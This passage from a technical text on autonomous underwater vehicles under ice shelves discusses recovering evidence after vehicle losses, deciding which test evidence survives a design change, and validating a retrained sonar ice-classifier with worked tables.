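The logs of Autosub2's and Ran's final missions were lost with the vehicles. Without contact, their operators could neither help nor find out what had gone wrong. Even a little information could have helped. Suppose an AUV has an acoustic beacon that runs on its own battery and changes its signal when the vehicle aborts. If listeners would hear the changed signal in 90% of aborts but only 5% of power failures, hearing it would raise the probability of an abort from the Autosub2 inquiry's figure of 50% to 95%.

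Distance limits this method. Ran's acoustic link reached 2 to 3 km, but the vehicle went up to 17 km into the Dotson cavity. A simpler beacon signal may carry farther, but a ship at the edge might still not hear it. Even if the vehicle is found, it may not be retrievable. Griffiths and Trembanis think a remotely operated vehicle might reach an AUV within a few hundred metres of the ice front. Farther in, a team would have to know its position accurately and drill down to it, at great expense.

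Acoustic moorings at the ice edge can help with navigation. *Stochastic Guidance of Buoyancy Controlled Vehicles under Ice Shelves using Ocean Currents* (2024) describes four floats that drifted under the Dotson Ice Shelf in 2019 and recorded signals from three moorings. All four emerged after several months. But the recordings were on board, so if a float had stayed under the ice, its track would have been lost too. A team that mainly wants evidence after a loss should instead have the vehicle transmit and the moorings record.

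Ships can provide similar tracking in front of a glacier. Marine Technology News' *Sonardyne USBL Systems Set Sail on Glacier Climate Mission* (2026) describes plans to track several AUVs from a research ship and a smaller boat while the AUVs map the underwater face of a Greenland glacier. The tracking should provide an outside record of each vehicle's movements near the face, but it would not reach far into a cavity.

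Just before a vehicle enters a dangerous stretch, it can surface and send its log by radio or satellite. The team then knows the vehicle's condition at that point, for instance whether a motor was already slowing down. If the team also keeps copies of the software, settings and mission plan, it can replay the mission in a simulator after a loss to learn which explanations are possible, though not which one is true.

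When several explanations remain, a team has to decide which to act on. UNOLS, an association of American oceanographic institutions, published an outline for the inquiry into the loss of the research vehicle Nereus. The outline has investigators list the ten most likely failures and consider the time and resources needed to reduce the risk of each. This is sensible because a cheap repair to the third most likely fault may lower the overall risk more than an expensive attempt to prevent the first.

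### Which evidence survives a change

Changes that teams make to a vehicle for good reasons can have unexpected effects. Before mission 385, Autosub3's team removed an upward-looking instrument that measured currents, which caused the vehicle to head off uncontrolled. Equipment can also change within a single campaign. Ran carried a long-range sounder on its preliminary missions and a mapping sonar in its place when it surveyed the ice.

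Retesting also has to last long enough. In 1999, a software bug left an earlier Autosub stuck in an oval pattern in the North Sea, seven hours after launch. The time before the bug appeared depended on the vehicle's course, and seven hours was the shortest possible, so a six-hour trial after a software update could not have revealed it.

A reasonable rule is to keep a piece of earlier evidence only if someone can explain why the change could not have altered the result. The team repeats everything else, starting with the cheapest test that could reveal a difference. In practice, this takes four steps:

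1. List what has changed, including timing, power use, weight and settings. A new environment counts as a change in what the sensors receive.
2. Use the wiring and the code to find every part that receives information from the changed part or shares a computer, power supply or network with it.
3. Repeat the evidence for each claim in the assurance case that depends on any of these parts.
4. If a result differs unexpectedly, find out why, add the cause to the list and return to step 2.

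An explanation can be wrong, as it might well have been for the instrument removed before mission 385. So the team should also make at least one short dive with the complete vehicle after any change, however harmless it seems.

### A changed sonar classifier

Suppose a team has a neural network that marks ice in sonar images and uses the result to choose a route. On the last campaign it missed some smooth ridges, so the team retrains it with images of them. A plain echo sounder and the verified stopping rule still protect the vehicle from collisions. The new network runs on the same computer as the stopping controller. Applying the rule gives:

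| Earlier evidence | Does it still count? | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missions without leaks | Yes | Nothing |
| Battery tests | Yes, if the new network uses no more power | Measure its power use on land |
| Proof of the stopping rule | Yes, but the assumed delay may be wrong | Measure the longest delay again |
| Recognition tests on stored images | No | Run the old and new networks on the same images |
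| Simulated missions | Only those that did not use the network | Repeat the others, including some at full length |
| Dives steered by the old network | Yes for most equipment, no for the choice of route | Build up a new record in stages |

The delay is easy to overlook. If the new network occupies the shared computer for longer and raises the controller's worst-case delay from 2 to 2.5 seconds, the example AUV from earlier needs 18.0 metres instead of 16.3 to stop from 2 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but the vehicle has to keep a larger distance or slow down.

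The team then compares the networks on 2,000 images of ice that neither network saw in training:

| Type of ice | Images | Missed by the old network | Missed by the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1,800 | 36 (2%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Fractured | 200 | 4 (2%) | 14 (7%) |
| All | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 20 (1%) |

The new network misses half as many images overall, but it is worse at recognising fractured ice. If half the ice on the next route is fractured, it would miss about 3.7% of images, nearly twice as many as the old one. The team could keep the old network for that route or retrain the new one with more images of fractures. Before choosing, the team should check where the 14 missed images came from. If they all show the same ridge, they are repeated examples of one failure, and the 7% miss rate for fractured ice is very uncertain.

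Once the new network passes these tests, the team can run it during a dive without giving it control. The old network chooses the route while the computer records what the new one would have done. This tests the new network on real ice at little extra risk, provided the computer can run both networks without delaying the stopping controller. But the vehicle sees only the ice along the old network's route, so the recording cannot show where the new network would have led it. The team therefore still needs dives in which the new network chooses the route, first in open water with simulated ice and then close enough to the ice edge for the crew to track and recover the vehicle.
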